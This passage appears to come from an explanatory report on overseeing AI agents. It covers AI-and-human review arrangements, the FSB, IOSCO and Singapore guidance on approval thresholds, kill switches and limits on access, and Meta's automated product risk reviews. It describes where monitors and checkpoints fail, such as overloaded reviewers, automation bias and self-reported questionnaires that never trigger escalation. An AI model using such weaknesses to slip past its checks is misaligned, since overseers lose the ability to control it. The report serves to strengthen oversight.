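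It makes more sense to give the human reviewers fewer cases and more time. As with routing by confidence, they need to see a random sample of the actions that the AI reviewer allowed, as well as the ones it found doubtful. When the AI reviewer keeps blocking the agent on a claim, the agency would do better to pause the claim and have a caseworker read the whole file. Sending people a flood of requests would recreate the conditions in which the testers did worst.

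None of the three arrangements is enough on its own for an agent that can do serious harm, but each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. The benefits agency could cap what its agent may pay, have a second AI check every action, and keep caseworkers for decisions to end a payment.

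### What financial regulators and Singapore recommend

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, recommends elements of all three arrangements. Its consultation draft of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggests that firms:

- define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval;
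- require approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value;
- restrict agents' direct access to payment systems until a person steps in to execute the payment;
- have a "kill switch" that can shut an agent down completely or return its work to people in stages;
- investigate reviewers who approve an agent's recommendations every time.

The draft also says that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by AI, but that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". In one such arrangement, which it calls "AI-in-the-loop", people respond to AI-generated alerts.

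The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that they "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for where a firm puts its checkpoints, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague will check the tasks that juniors find hard, and may not check easy tasks that no person would get wrong but an agent might.

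The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected to the draft calling them a "menu". It argued that firms with a commercial reason to move fast could choose whatever they were already doing. The FSB has no power to bind firms, so whether they can do so depends on whether national regulators turn the practices into requirements. A fixed rule would have drawbacks too, because a single approval threshold would be too low for some banks and too high for others.

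The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate capital markets, issued its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026 for supervisors rather than firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the toolkit covers a system's whole life and applies to agents as well as older types of AI. It is non-binding and does not prescribe one form of human review, so its influence will come through the questions supervisors ask. In *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, the software vendor ipushpull expects IOSCO's terms to reach national rulebooks within a year or two and argues that the toolkit helps supervisors check whether oversight is real. A trading firm could prepare by recording how long it took to stop its agents in its last rehearsal and how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

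In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework that applies beyond finance and is separate from the central bank's guidelines on AI risk. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they deploy it, and to identify checkpoints that need human approval, such as irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check that human oversight remains effective over time, which is important because people may review poorly even at well-chosen checkpoints.

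### Meta's automated risk reviews

Software can also take over a company's decisions about whether its products are safe to launch. For years, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, assessed whether new features could violate privacy, harm young people or spread harmful content. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those that raised new risks or whose teams asked for a human review.

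Meta's reasons were speed and better use of its experts. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because people can do only so much, but that the systems also need human checks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, saying automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

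The documents NPR saw suggested a wider scope, with Meta considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. One former executive said that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would increase risks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, saw room for some automation but warned that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Krieger pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

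The critics' point about self-assessment is the most serious, because it concerns the escalation path. The software relies mainly on answers from the team that wants to launch the product. If the team does not realise that a feature could expose teenagers' locations, it will not mention this in the questionnaire, and nothing will send the project to a person. The team can ask for a human review, but it has little reason to risk a delay.

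Meta's audits could show whether this happens if the auditors select automated approvals at random and examine the products themselves. An auditor who only rereads the questionnaire will miss whatever the team left out. The audit should count how many approved launches a human reviewer would have stopped or changed, and Meta would need the same figure for its old process to know whether the automated one is worse.
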